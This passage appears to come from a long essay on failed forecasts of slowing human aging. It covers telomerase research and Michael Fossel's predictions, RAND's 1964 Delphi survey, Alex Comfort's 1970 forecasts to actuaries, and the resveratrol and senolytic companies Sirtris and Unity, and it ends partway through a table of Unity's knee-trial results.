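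Some cells avoid this. In the 1980s Greider and Elizabeth Blackburn discovered telomerase in a single-celled pond organism. The enzyme carries a short piece of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, and uses it as a template to add new repeats to the end of one DNA strand. Another enzyme then fills in the opposite strand. Telomerase keeps the telomeres of eggs and sperm long. Most other human cells make little or no telomerase, but researchers have found it in about 90 percent of tumors.

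In January 1998 scientists at Geron, a Californian biotechnology company, and the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center published a test of whether telomere loss causes cells to stop dividing. They inserted the gene for the working part of telomerase into human skin and retina cells that did not make the enzyme. Untreated cells stopped dividing as usual, but the treated cells rebuilt their telomeres and kept dividing, with normal chromosomes. Wade (1998), in *Hope on Aging but Concern About Cancer*, reported that some had divided 90 times, compared with the usual 50. Menon, in *Immortal Cells*, wrote that Geron's cells were approaching 400 divisions after nearly two years. *Reconstitution of telomerase activity in normal human cells* (1998), published within weeks of the first paper, described the same effect, whereas nobody had managed to repeat Carrel's result in decades.

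### The forecasts of the 1990s

Some forecasters made their predictions before the experiment. Michael Fossel, a professor of clinical medicine at Michigan State University, wrote in *Reversing Human Aging* (first published in 1996) that "within the next two decades we will extend the healthy human life-span indefinitely" (Fossel, 1997). He expected healthy lives to last perhaps twice as long as today's or more. According to Kirkus Reviews (1996), he predicted that drugs that block telomerase would cure cancer within ten years, and that drugs that switch it on would prevent the diseases of old age by 2015. His forecast was unusually easy to check because he named a mechanism, a result and a deadline.

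Fossel was much less certain in an interview in Life Extension Magazine's *Turning on Telomerase To Stop Cell Aging*. He separated a weak hypothesis, that telomere shortening times the aging of cells, from a strong one, that it times the aging of the whole body. He thought most informed researchers accepted the weak hypothesis and very few accepted the strong one. His forecast depended on the strong hypothesis, but he called the data for it weak. He suggested a lifespan of 200 years mainly because 1,000 would make people laugh and one extra year would bore them.

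He also recalled from his book that half of all people would live to age 1,776 if injuries were the only cause of death and the risk stayed at that of American 30-year-olds in 1960. That implies a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 2,600. The figure is an estimate of how long people would live without aging under ideal conditions, and is not evidence that telomerase could stop aging.

Time's 1996 article *Can We Stay Young?* described researchers who hoped to double or triple life expectancy, though Harley, by then at Geron, expected only to treat aging "in very specific areas". Frost reports in *Six weird ways experts once thought we would live longer* that the futurist Peter Schwartz predicted in 1998 that biotechnology could reverse aging by 2010, leaving people in their "biological 40s".

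Geron's shares rose 44 percent in a day in 1998, but the news coverage was mixed. Life Extension Magazine quotes a host of the American television program 20/20 announcing that researchers had found "the mechanism that makes us age". Scientific American's *Turning Back the Strands of Time* said telomerase "may well be the elixir of youth". But CNN's *Scientists Discover Cellular 'Fountain of Youth'* (1998) said the finding would not make anyone younger, and BioCentury's *Geron's fundamental advance* (1998) called the research early-stage.

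Robert Weinberg, a leading cancer geneticist, raised the most serious objections in Wade's article. He argued that if telomeres set the human lifespan, some people should die because their vital cells run out of telomere, and he knew of no evidence that anyone did. He suggested that everyone might have enough telomere to live to 200. He also thought the limit on cell division protects people from cancer by stopping a growing tumor, so giving telomerase to every cell would be "a very bad thing".

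### What followed in mice and people

Experiments in mice had already given reason for caution. In 1997 Greider's team bred mice with no working telomerase, and the mice were still healthy after several generations. Ordinary laboratory mice have telomeres several times longer than people's, and many of their tissues make telomerase, yet they live for only two or three years, so telomere shortening cannot be the main cause of their aging. After several more generations, the mice without telomerase did develop very short telomeres, and they became infertile and aged early. Very short telomeres are therefore harmful, but ordinary mice do not live long enough to develop them.

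Adding telomerase gave mixed results. Some mice engineered to make extra telomerase developed more tumors. In 2012 María Blasco's laboratory in Madrid used a virus to deliver the gene to adult mice. Median lifespan rose 24 percent in mice treated at one year old and 13 percent in those treated at two, with no increase in cancer. This is the best evidence that telomerase can lengthen an animal's life. Even if people gained 24 percent, a life expectancy of 80 would rise to about 99, which is far from an indefinite lifespan.

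No trial has shown that telomerase lengthens human life. People with short telomeres tend to die sooner, according to a Danish study of 65,000 people listed in Live Forever Club's *Michael Fossel*, but short telomeres may be a result of poor health as well as a cause. Genetic evidence helps to separate cause from result, because people inherit telomere length before they become ill. In 2017 Philip Haycock and colleagues estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in inherited telomere length cuts the risk of coronary heart disease by about a fifth and multiplies the risk of glioma, a brain cancer, by about five. Longer telomeres also raised the risk of several other cancers. Weinberg was largely right about the trade-off but too sweeping about deaths, since in rare families faulty telomerase leads to bone marrow failure or fatal scarring of the lungs.

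Geron did eventually bring a telomerase drug to market, but the drug blocks the enzyme. BioProcess Online (1998) explained that such drugs should exhaust the telomeres of tumor cells before those of healthy cells, because tumor cells' telomeres are already short. American regulators approved Geron's drug, imetelstat, in June 2024 for anemia in some patients with myelodysplastic syndromes, a group of blood cancers. The approval came 18 years after Fossel's date for a cure for all cancers. In the decisive trial, about 40 percent of patients taking imetelstat went at least eight weeks without a blood transfusion, compared with 15 percent on a placebo.

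Fossel's deadline for indefinite life passed in 2016. In 2015 he had published *The Telomerase Revolution*, promising in its subtitle that the enzyme "will soon lead to longer, healthier lives". Vision's *How to Undo Aging* describes him at 66 leading a company, Telocyte, that hopes to reverse Alzheimer's disease. In February 2023 Telocyte was still raising money to take a telomerase gene therapy into the clinic.

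### Why immortal cells do not make an immortal body

The 1920s claim about cells was false, because normal chicken cells stop dividing. Feeding the culture with extract that contained no living cells would have exposed the error within months, and Parker's refrigerator nearly did so by accident. Other laboratories' failures should also have counted as evidence, but biologists blamed each dead culture on the experimenter's incompetence, so no result could have refuted Carrel.

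The 1998 claim about cells was true, but the inference from cells to the body failed. A culture survives as long as some of its cells keep dividing, but a person needs particular cells to keep doing their jobs in the right places. Most neurons and heart muscle cells rarely or never divide, so a limit on division cannot directly explain why they fail. Fossel replied that these cells depend on others that do divide, such as those lining the blood vessels. That is plausible for heart disease, but he called his extension of the idea to Alzheimer's "sheer speculation".

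The clearest counterexample to the inference from immortal cells to immortal bodies was available long before 1998. HeLa cells, the first human cells to divide indefinitely in the laboratory, came from the tumor that killed Henrietta Lacks in 1951, and they are still dividing. Mice also provided evidence against the inference in the 1990s, since they have long telomeres and active telomerase but short lives. The present form of the idea is cellular reprogramming, which returns mature cells to a younger state, and it raises the same question of whether a change in cells makes animals live longer.

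## Expert forecasts of the 1960s and 1970s

Most earlier forecasters spoke only for themselves, but in the 1960s some researchers began asking groups of experts when science would control aging. The best-known survey came from RAND, a research organization in California that worked mainly for the US Air Force. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) gives predictions about the next fifty years from 82 people, divided into six panels on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons.

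### The RAND survey

Gordon and Helmer ran a Delphi study, a forecast made by polling experts in rounds and showing them each other's answers between rounds. RAND researchers had devised the method in the late 1940s, according to a later RAND report, and hundreds of other Delphi studies followed. The experts did not meet to discuss the questions, which was meant to stop them from following the most persuasive speaker or defending an opinion only because they had already stated it in public.

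Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart. The science panel first suggested breakthroughs that the world needed and could achieve within fifty years, which produced a list of 49. In the second round each member estimated how likely each breakthrough was to come in each of several future periods. Gordon and Helmer used these estimates to work out the year by which each member gave the breakthrough an even chance of having happened. The median, or middle, year became the panel's forecast. A quarter of the years fell before the lower quartile and a quarter after the upper one, so the gap between the two showed how much the panel disagreed. In the last two rounds members with unusual dates gave their reasons, and everyone could revise their estimates. For the correction of hereditary defects, the quartiles moved from 1982 and 2033 to 1990 and 2010, and the median moved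 from 1993 to 2000.

One item on the list was chemical control of the aging process, "permitting extension of life span by 50 years". Nearly all the panel agreed that this would happen and disagreed only about when. The British gerontologist Alex Comfort (1970), in *Gerontology*, gave the panel's median as 2023. Gordon and Helmer drew the dates as bars on a chart, and Comfort's date fits their order. Aging comes 24th of 31 breakthroughs, directly after a link between the brain and a computer, which had a median of 2020.

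The item was unclear about what would increase by fifty years. The last questionnaire referred to the average life span, but in their sketch of the year 2100 Gordon and Helmer wrote of a life expectancy of over 100. American life expectancy was about 70 in 1964, so adding fifty years would have raised it to 120. Under the Gompertz law, that would require dividing death rates at every age by 76. A panelist who pictured a few people reaching 120 would have given a much earlier date than one who pictured the average person doing so. Gordon and Helmer admitted that many of their questions, "perhaps even a majority", were ambiguous.

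Gordon and Helmer also asked three of the panels for the year by which they were 90 percent confident of each event. For events that the panels expected by 2000, the 90 percent date was typically 1.8 times as far away as the even-chance date. An event with an even chance of happening within 20 years, for example, would have a 90 percent chance of happening within 36. Aging lay beyond the range in which they measured this ratio, but if the ratio held there too, the panel would have been 90 percent sure of controlling aging only by about 2070. The even-chance date has passed, but forecasts made with 50 percent confidence should miss about half the time, so the panel's other forecasts are a fairer test.

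### Hits and misses

The panel did well on several medical items. It expected simple and cheap contraception, by a pill or other means, by 1970, and it expected organ transplants and artificial organs to be common by 1984. RAND's own review of the survey, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), counted oral contraception and artificial organs as successes. These predictions required little foresight, because American regulators had approved the contraceptive pill in 1960 and surgeons in Boston had transplanted a kidney between identical twins in 1954.

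The forecast for hereditary defects was more impressive. The panel's median date was 2000. That year, doctors in Paris reported that they had restored the immune systems of babies with an inherited deficiency by giving their cells a working gene, a kind of treatment that did not exist in 1964.

Other forecasts were much too early. The panel expected fusion power by 1986, control over regional weather by 1990, and a general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases by 1994. Its population experts' forecast of about 8 billion people in 2100 was too low. Bauman noted that the world already had 7.8 billion in 2020, and that nobody had yet controlled aging.

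The science panel had little expertise in aging. Gordon and Helmer's list of respondents by profession had no category for biologists or physicians. The largest groups were 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, 14 mathematicians and logicians, and 12 economists. The science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke also took part, and Asimov had trained as a biochemist. Of the people who answered any of the four science questionnaires, nearly half answered only one, and 8 percent answered all four. One respondent complained that he would rather have one expert's opinion than several "diluted by a multitude of incompetent guessers".

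The American drug company Smith, Kline and French also ran a Delphi study in the same decade. According to Comfort, the company's experts gave 1993 as the median date for a "significant extension" of lifespan through control of aging, thirty years before the RAND panel's date. The two forecasts may be closer than they seem, because ten extra years could count as significant, while RAND had asked about fifty extra years. Comfort added that a third of the respondents in one of the two studies thought research on aging was unnecessary.

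The Office of Health Economics' *Medicines in the 1990s* (1969), a British drug forecast, treated aging as one more condition to work on, with its own heading alongside cancer, heart disease and mental disorders. But according to Time's *The Futurists*, an essay about predictions for the year 2000, even the most optimistic experts saw no real sign that they could learn enough about aging to lengthen the average life dramatically.

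### Comfort's case to the actuaries

Comfort gave the most carefully argued forecast of the period in an address to the Faculty of Actuaries, the professional body for Scottish actuaries, on February 16, 1970. Like Keyfitz seven years later, he argued that curing the leading diseases would add little to life expectancy. He estimated the gain from curing heart disease, cancer and stroke together at five to seven years.

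Comfort thought slowing aging itself would do more. Each species loses its vigor at such a steady rate that he suspected a biological clock, or several, behind the many changes of old age. If doctors could slow the clock, an 80-year-old would have the health of an untreated 70-year-old, and most diseases would come later. He also thought cancer should be easier to postpone than to cure.

His evidence came from rats and mice, whose lives researchers could lengthen by 20 to 40 percent with fairly simple diets or chemicals. In one experiment he described, mice fasted every third day from weaning, ate as much as they liked on the other days, and did not make up for the missed food. In the larger experiments, such diets shifted the whole survival curve to later ages, rather than only helping more animals reach the usual maximum age. The underfed animals also stayed active and burned more calories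 over their lives than normal ones, so they were not living longer simply by living more slowly.

The actuaries raised two objections that later proved important. One asked whether a diet that worked from weaning would help a man who started at 50. Comfort replied that changing the diet abruptly in middle age could kill the mice, but that the American researcher Morris Ross had found a complicated method that gave older animals large gains. Another actuary asked whether the normal diet was too rich, so that the hungry mice were merely avoiding the harm of overeating. Comfort agreed that laboratory mice were "grossly overfed".

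Two American teams began experiments on rhesus monkeys in the late 1980s, and the results supported the second objection. In Wisconsin, monkeys on a restricted diet outlived those allowed to eat freely from a diet high in sugar. At the National Institute on Aging, the comparison monkeys received measured portions of a healthier diet, and restriction did not lengthen life. If part of the benefit comes from avoiding overeating, people who already eat moderately have less to gain than the mice did.

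### A quick test for slow aging

Researchers had not tried these treatments on people because a trial that measured deaths would take 20 or 30 years. A shorter trial could not have detected a benefit. Comfort expected about 30 deaths in five years among 500 men who were 50 at the start, or 15 in each half of the group. If the men in one half took a treatment that slowed aging by a third, they would have the bodies of 70-year-olds at 80, but after five years they would be less than two years younger, biologically, than the other men. By the Gompertz law, the treatment would prevent about one death in that time.

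Comfort proposed to measure the rate of aging directly, using a set of tests he had published in *Test-battery to measure ageing-rate in man* (Comfort, 1969). Over three to five years, doctors would take several dozen measurements of treated and untreated volunteers, such as skin elasticity, hearing, nail calcium and intelligence test scores. Each measurement had to change steadily with age, and by enough to show a difference within the trial. The measurements also had to be as unrelated to each other as possible. A treatment might improve one of them through a side effect, but Comfort argued that if it slowed the changes in all of them at once, it would very probably postpone death too.

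His model for this was a study in which J. W. Hollingsworth and colleagues tested about 450 Japanese people to find out whether survivors of the Hiroshima bomb were aging faster than others. Nine of their measurements combined had a correlation with age of nearly 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect match. They found no sign of faster aging in the survivors.

The weakness of Comfort's tests is that a drug could pass some of them by changing only the outward signs of age, as hair dye does, without delaying death. The measurements that best track age may also differ from those that best predict death. Comfort left out cholesterol because it rises and then falls as people get older, but according to the United Nations' *The Biology of Aging* (2025), it is among the blood measurements that correlate highly with disease and death. To know whether the tests worked, doctors would have had to follow the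 volunteers until they died, which Comfort thought might take 40 years.

### How Comfort's dates turned out

Comfort gave dates for his forecasts, most of them conditional. He assumed that the United States would keep spending at least $40 million a year on aging research. He regarded these forecasts as the slowest progress anyone should expect.

| Forecast made in February 1970 | Condition | Result |
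|---|---|---|
| Experiments on delaying human aging under way by 1975, probably at several centers | American funding at least maintained | First large trial of long-term calorie restriction in healthy people began in 2007 |
| Some agent that appears to slow human aging known by 1985 | A rodent technique works directly in people | None |
| At least one proven way to extend vigorous life by up to 20 percent by 1990 | "some decent human experimentation" | None by 1990 or since |
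| Treatment simple and cheap, spreading worldwide as fast as antibiotics | A treatment exists | No treatment to judge |

The forecast for 1975 is the easiest to judge, because Comfort called it "virtually certain" and its condition was mild. American support for the field did not collapse, and Congress created the National Institute on Aging in 1974, but the experiments did not happen. The forecasts for 1985 and 1990 depended on those experiments, so strictly speaking neither failed. That verdict is too generous, though, because Comfort had told his audience to start thinking about the effects of longer lives on business and politics.

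The CALERIE trial, funded by the National Institute on Aging, began in 2007. Researchers at three American centers recruited about 220 healthy people between 21 and 50 who were not obese. They randomly assigned two-thirds of them to eat 25 percent fewer calories for two years, while the rest ate as usual. The dieters cut their calories by only about 12 percent, but they lost about a tenth of their weight, and their blood pressure and cholesterol improved. The main measures were body temperature and metabolic rate adjusted for body size, because both fall in underfed rodents. After two years, neither differed clearly between the groups.

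Other researchers later applied several aging clocks, the modern successors to Comfort's battery, to blood from the participants. One clock showed the dieters aging 2 to 3 percent more slowly than the other participants, a small effect, and the remaining clocks showed no significant difference. The trial is the nearest anyone has come to carrying out his proposal, but two years is too short to show what the diet would do over a lifetime, and the participants were younger than the 50-year-old men he wanted to recruit.

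Comfort had already doubted that people would put up with an uncomfortable diet to live longer, since they went on smoking. He suggested that a drug might instead block the digestion of starch, so that people could eat as before. Acarbose, a diabetes drug that works in roughly this way, later lengthened the lives of male mice by about a fifth, though nobody has shown that it does so in people.

Comfort told the actuaries that if he could start a trial at once, he would begin with natural, non-toxic antioxidants rather than diet. These substances neutralize the reactive molecules then thought to damage cells. Researchers later tested antioxidants such as beta-carotene and vitamin E on tens of thousands of people, hoping to prevent cancer and heart disease. The pills did not lengthen life, and beta-carotene raised smokers' risk of lung cancer. Comfort's preferred treatment would therefore probably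 have failed even if governments had paid for his trial in 1975.

The 1990 date also conflicts with his statement that a treatment that seemed to slow aging "would not be fully proven until most of the untreated controls had aged". Men who joined a trial at 50 in 1975 would have been only 65 in 1990. Nobody could have proved by then that the treatment extended vigorous life unless doctors accepted the battery as proof before anyone could check it against deaths.

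### Bjorksten's 800 years

Comfort did not claim to know what the clock was, but Johan Bjorksten, a Finnish-born chemist who worked in Wisconsin, thought he did. According to his cross-linking theory, reactive substances in the body tie large molecules such as proteins and DNA together, much as tanning does when it turns hide into leather. The body cannot undo most of these links, so they accumulate, tissues stiffen and the molecules stop working. Bjorksten looked for enzymes small enough to get between the linked molecules and cut them apart.

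Cross-links build up with age and help to stiffen the arteries and skin, but this does not show that they determine lifespan. Comfort told the actuaries that a colleague had measured molecular damage in kangaroo tail tendons and calculated that a tail could last about 250 years. He pointed out that kangaroos die of other causes. Alagebrium, a drug meant to break some cross-links, made older people's arteries more flexible in an early trial, but its developer stopped work on it in 2009 without having shown that it prevented disease or death.

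Bjorksten's forecasts grew much faster than his evidence. When the American writer Robert Anton Wilson first wrote about the subject in 1973, the most optimistic prediction he could find in Bjorksten's work was that people might soon live to 140. In 1977 Bjorksten told the San Francisco Chronicle that he expected human life to reach 800 years. *Learning From the Past*, a 2009 post on the longevity advocacy blog Fight Aging!, quotes at length the article in which Wilson reported both forecasts.

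In the model population, people whose risk of dying stopped rising at 40 would live to about 700 on average. For the average to reach 800, aging would have to stop completely a year or two before 40. Breaking cross-links would achieve that only if they caused nearly all of aging, and Bjorksten had not shown this even in animals.

Wilson presented the jump from 140 to 800 years as a sign of how fast the field was moving. He thought there had probably been more progress since 1970 than in all of earlier history, and he told readers that they might live a thousand years or longer. But both figures were one man's forecasts. Nobody's life had become longer, and Wilson cited no experiment from those four years that would justify adding 660 years. Comfort had offered up to 20 percent more vigorous life to people who took a treatment that did not yet exist, while Wilson told his readers that the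 insurance companies' tables were already obsolete for them. Wilson died in 2007 at 74, close to the median age at death of 72.5 given in those tables.

### Why careful forecasters also missed

Bjorksten's errors are easy to explain. Comfort's forecasts are more useful to study because he knew the field, distinguished slowing aging from curing diseases, and stated what his forecasts depended on.

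Comfort attached conditions to his forecasts but was still not cautious enough about the dates. For the 1990 forecast to come true, somebody had to fund a trial, a treatment that worked in rodents had to work in people, the test battery had to detect the effect, and mortality data had to confirm it. If each step had a 70 percent chance of succeeding on time, the chance of all four would have been 24 percent. Comfort called the forecast a guess "with reasonable probability", but he seems to have judged the steps separately.

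He also overestimated how much anyone had to gain from the first step. He expected drug companies to press regulators to assess an anti-aging drug, which would force somebody to set up a testing center "at any moment now". But no company could patent eating less, and a company with a promising drug could get it to market sooner by testing it against a disease.

The RAND panel made a different mistake, if it made one. Its members knew of no treatment that added anything like fifty years to human or animal life, so they had no basis for working out a date. Medicine had recently gained antibiotics and the polio vaccine, and they may have supposed that a treatment for aging would follow. They sensibly allowed for a large error, but this meant that their forecast could have done little to help anyone planning pensions or research in 1964.

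Advocates of longevity research explain the failure differently. The Fight Aging! post argued that the optimists of the 1970s failed because their technology was too primitive and nobody was going to spend the enormous sums needed to make up for it. It also argued that biotechnology had become good enough by 2009, and that any further failure would come from a lack of money. More money would certainly have brought Comfort's experiments forward, but it would not have made mice a better guide to people. When researchers finally ran large trials of antioxidants, the results were negative.

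## Resveratrol and senolytic drugs: from mouse results to companies

Nobody paid for the human trials Comfort wanted in the 1970s, but by the 2000s investors were willing to pay, and two companies took ideas about aging from laboratory animals to patients. Sirtris Pharmaceuticals tried to copy the effects of a low-calorie diet, starting with resveratrol, a substance in red wine. Unity Biotechnology tried to kill senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but do not die. Both companies had striking results in mice, and their founders predicted large changes in human aging, but neither brought a drug to market.

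### The sirtuin theory

Sirtris grew out of research on yeast. A yeast cell produces daughter cells one at a time until it dies, and biologists often measure its lifespan by counting the daughters. In the 1990s Leonard Guarente's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that a gene called SIR2 helps control that number. Loops of stray DNA build up in old yeast cells and eventually kill them, and the enzyme that SIR2 codes for slows the build-up. Animals have similar enzymes, and biologists call the family sirtuins. The closest human relative of the yeast enzyme is SIRT1.

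Sirtuins remove small chemical tags, called acetyl groups, from other proteins. They need a molecule called NAD to do this, and because cells also use NAD to get energy from food, Guarente suspected that sirtuins respond to hunger. He proposed that when food is short, they strengthen a cell's defenses and slow aging until food is plentiful again. This would explain why mice live longer on 30 to 40 percent fewer calories. If he was right, a drug that activated SIRT1 could give people the same benefits without the diet.

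Problems with the sirtuin theory appeared early. In 2004 Brian Kennedy and Matt Kaeberlein, two of Guarente's former students, reported that a sparse diet could slow aging even in yeast without sirtuins. According to *Crosstalk between Oxidative Stress and SIRT1*, a 2013 review, the DNA loops that kill old yeast cells play no part in the aging of mammals.

### From yeast to overfed mice

After training with Guarente, David Sinclair started his own laboratory at Harvard and looked for a drug that would activate sirtuins. In 2003 he and Konrad Howitz, of the company Biomol, tested small molecules on human SIRT1 and gave the promising ones to yeast. Resveratrol worked best and lengthened the yeast's lifespan by 70 percent. Harvard's news office claimed in *Wine molecule slows aging process* (Harvard Gazette, 2003) that resveratrol could also slow the aging of human cells.

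A 2006 experiment made resveratrol famous. Sinclair and Rafael de Cabo of the National Institute on Aging put one-year-old mice on a fatty diet and gave some of them resveratrol. By 114 weeks of age, 58 percent of the overfed mice without the drug had died, compared with 42 percent of those given it, according to *Translatability of life‐extending pharmacological treatments between different species*, a 2024 review. The treated mice also responded better to insulin. In the same month, a French team partly funded by Sirtris reported that much higher doses kept overfed mice slim and doubled how far they could run.

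But about 42 percent of the mice on an ordinary diet had died too. Resveratrol had cancelled the harm of overeating without making the animals live longer than normal. In 1970, an actuary in Comfort's audience had raised the same doubt about underfed mice. Kaeberlein asked for a repeat with mice on a normal diet, and resveratrol did not extend their lives. The review *The goal of geroscience is life extension* lists three mouse studies that found no gain in lifespan, including work by the Interventions Testing Program, an American project that tests such compounds in normal mice.

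The dose was also far more than anyone could get by drinking wine. Sinclair's mice received 22 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. For a 68-kilogram person, that is about 1.5 grams, the amount in 500 to 1,000 liters of red wine. Pharmacologists usually divide mouse doses by about 12 for people, to allow for the difference in body size, but a person would still need at least 40 liters a day.

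### What the founders of Sirtris forecast

Sinclair's early forecast was more ambitious than it sounded. O'Neill's *In Methuselah's Mould* (2004) reported that he ridiculed the idea of people living 70 percent longer, as the yeast had, but thought it would be great to give them "an extra five years" with less disease. By the Gompertz law, five extra years would require cutting death rates by about 35 percent at every age, which is more than a cure for cancer would achieve. Sinclair gave no date, but he expected such drugs within his lifetime.

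In 2004 David Sinclair and Christoph Westphal, a venture capitalist, founded Sirtris. The company had raised $82 million in venture capital by January 2007, according to *Can red wine help you live forever?* (Stipp, 2007). In *The Enthusiast*, a profile published by MIT Technology Review in August 2007, a reporter asked Sinclair when the treatment would be ready for people. "This will impact humans within a decade," he answered. The profile also quoted the Harvard biologist Lloyd Demetrius, who expected resveratrol's effect on the maximum human lifespan to be "almost zero" because evolution had shaped the lifespans of mice and people so differently.

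Westphal tried to sound more cautious. He told Stipp that Sirtris wanted to cure diseases of aging, not aging itself, and that he feared a "vortex of inflated expectations". But in the same interview he said that in mice, the company's drugs improved four measurements that predict a long life in people. Later that year, in an article that Weblog do Fraga (2007) reposted, he spoke of the "crazy idea that you can target genes that control the aging process".

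Sirtris's first drug, SRT501, was a concentrated form of resveratrol. In January 2008, as Dimond reported, the company announced that patients with type 2 diabetes who took it for 28 days had lower blood sugar after a glucose drink. Three months later GlaxoSmithKline (2008) agreed to buy Sirtris for about $720 million. According to BioCentury's *Sirtris, GlaxoSmithKline deal* (2008), the price was 84 percent above the shares' last market value.

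Westphal made his boldest forecast after the sale. Wade (2009), in *Quest for a Long Life Gains Scientific Respect*, reported from a conference at Harvard that Westphal expected "drugs that prolong longevity" in "five or six or seven years", or between 2014 and 2016. Sirtris then had four trials running, none of which could have shown whether anyone lived longer. Two tested SRT501 against cancer, and the others tested a newer compound, SRT2104, in people with diabetes and in elderly patients.

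### The dispute over the enzyme

By then researchers at other laboratories doubted that resveratrol activated SIRT1. Howitz and Sinclair had searched for activators using a short piece of protein with an acetyl group and a fluorescent dye attached. When SIRT1 removed the acetyl group, a second chemical step made the dye glow, so a brighter sample meant a more active enzyme. In 2005 two teams reported that resveratrol sped up the reaction only when the dye was present. Cells contain no such dye, so the effect could have come from the test itself. One of the teams included the chief scientist of Elixir, a rival company.

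The dispute also cast doubt on Sirtris's own compounds, because the company had found them using similar labeled fragments. In 2010 scientists at the drug company Pfizer reported that these compounds, too, failed to activate SIRT1 when it acted on natural proteins.

Some later evidence supported Sinclair. Gertz, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *A Molecular Mechanism for Direct Sirtuin Activation by Resveratrol*, found that resveratrol stimulated SIRT1 on protein fragments with or without the dye, and that it inhibited another human sirtuin, SIRT3. In March 2013 Sinclair's team replaced the dye with natural amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and the reaction still worked, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Scientists shed light on how resveratrol works*. These compounds probably activate SIRT1 on some proteins and not on others. That settles the chemical question mostly in Sinclair's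 favor, but it does not show that activating SIRT1 slows aging.

The evidence that extra sirtuin lengthens life had weakened too. In 2011 Camilla Burnett and colleagues repeated earlier experiments in which worms and flies with extra sirtuin had lived longer. When they matched the genetic backgrounds of the treated and untreated animals, the gain disappeared. *Finding Ponce de Leon's Pill*, a 2016 review, is more favorable, citing several other teams that found modest gains in worms and flies. In mice, extra SIRT1 throughout the body did not lengthen life, though extra SIRT1 in the brain alone did.

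### The end of Sirtris

GlaxoSmithKline closed the Sirtris site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in March 2013, less than two weeks after Sinclair's new paper appeared. About 60 people still worked there. In Xconomy's *GlaxoSmithKline Shuts Down Sirtris, Five Years After $720M Buyout* (2013), a company spokeswoman called the research "highly successful" and said it needed the larger firm's resources. The company hoped to have new drugs in clinical trials within three to four years. She also said it was too early to discuss whether SRT2104 worked, because the trials had been so small.

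GlaxoSmithKline abandoned SRT501 in 2010 after several patients in a trial for myeloma, a blood cancer, developed kidney failure. Carroll and McBride reported that the company had dropped at least two Sirtris compounds after early human tests, and that only one small study, in ulcerative colitis, was still recruiting.

No sirtuin activator has since become an approved medicine. The deadline for Westphal's forecast passed in 2016 and the deadline for Sinclair's in 2017. Many people take resveratrol as a supplement, so it has "impacted" them in a loose sense, but *Yeast Chronological Lifespan Model as a Tool for Screening Aging Interventions*, a 2026 review, still finds no robust evidence that resveratrol lengthens life in any mammal.

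### Killing senescent cells

The cells in Hayflick's cultures eventually became senescent, meaning they stopped dividing. Senescent cells also form in the body, for example when DNA is damaged. Because they don't divide, they help prevent cancer. But they become more common with age, and they release proteins that cause inflammation and can harm neighboring cells. Some biologists therefore suspected that a small number of them could do a lot of damage. Drugs that kill senescent cells are called senolytics.

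Jan van Deursen's team at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota used genetic engineering to test the idea in 2011, in mice with a genetic defect that makes senescent cells accumulate quickly and the animals age early. According to *Nothin’ Gonna Hold Me Back*, an article on the longevity advocacy site Lifespan.io, the team added a gene for a protein that can trigger a cell's death and linked it to the switch for p16, a gene active in senescent cells. Only cells with p16 switched on made the protein, and it stayed harmless until the mice received a chemical called AP20187. Treated mice kept their fat and muscle longer and developed cataracts later. They did not live much longer, probably because these animals usually die of heart failure, which the treatment did not prevent.

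In the 2016 experiment, the team gave normally aging mice AP20187 twice a week from the age of one year. Tumors appeared later, several organs deteriorated more slowly, and the Mayo Clinic reported that median lifespan rose by 17 to 35 percent, depending on the sex and strain of the mice. If the same percentages applied to people, a life expectancy of 80 would become 94 to 108. Dominic Withers, an aging researcher at Imperial College London who did not take part, told Scientific American (2016) that there was "every chance this will be a viable therapeutic option".

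AP20187 could not itself become a drug for people because it kills senescent cells only in animals that carry an added gene. A company would have to find a drug that killed these cells in people without the gene and spared healthy cells.

### Unity's forecasts

Unity Biotechnology announced its plans on the day the 2016 paper came out. Van Deursen was a co-founder, and the chief executive, Nathaniel David, had already started several biotechnology companies. In Xconomy's *Unity Bio Wants To “Lengthen Health Span,” But 1st Goals More Modest*, David described the plan as "Choose a disease, dose it locally, cure it". Only after that would the company try to extend healthspan.

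David also made much larger forecasts. In *Novato startup Unity Biotechnology tackles arthritis, glaucoma*, he told the North Bay Business Journal that if the company succeeded, "almost everybody you know will take it after they're 30". He thought revenue from an approved drug could be ten years away, which would have been 2026. The newspaper added that the market could reach $100 billion a year if 500 million older people each paid $1,000 every five years. In 2017 David told The New Yorker that Unity's drugs would "vaporize a third of human diseases in the developed world", a remark that the longevity blog Fight Aging! reprinted. The magazine credited the company's treatments with a 35 percent gain in the median lifespan of mice, which was the highest figure for the Mayo Clinic's engineered animals.

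David did say that nobody knew whether senescence was central to aging or "a sideshow", and he objected when people called Unity an anti-aging company. Soon after the company raised $116 million in the autumn of 2016, he told Quartz that he did not expect its drugs to extend lifespan radically. But in the same interview he asked how readers would like to die at 107 on the tennis court, or at 112 at the hands of a jealous lover, and said that this was "in the realm of the possible with this biology". An average gain of that size would be about the best the mouse result could support.

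### The knee trial

Unity's first drug, UBX0101, was for knee osteoarthritis, in which cartilage wears away and the joint hurts. It blocked contact between two proteins, p53 and MDM2, so that p53 could make senescent cells self-destruct. Unity hoped the surviving cells would then rebuild cartilage. In the second part of an early human trial, the drug did not beat a placebo by a statistically significant margin. According to FierceBiotech's *Buzzy anti-aging biotech Unity drops leading program after flop, shares in freefall*, the company saw enough promise in the data to continue.

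The phase 2 trial randomly assigned 183 patients with moderate to severe pain to a single injection of placebo or one of three doses of the drug. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who had received what. The main measure was how much the patients' own pain ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, had changed after 12 weeks. UNITY Biotechnology (2020) published the results that August.

| Injection | Patients | Average change in pain | Difference from placebo | P value |
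|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 46 | −1.017 | | |
| 0.5 mg | 45 | −0.924 | 0.093 worse | 0.52 |
| 2 mg | 46 | −1.052 | 0.035 better | 0.81 |
| 4 mg | 46 | −1.019 | 0.002 better | 0.99 |

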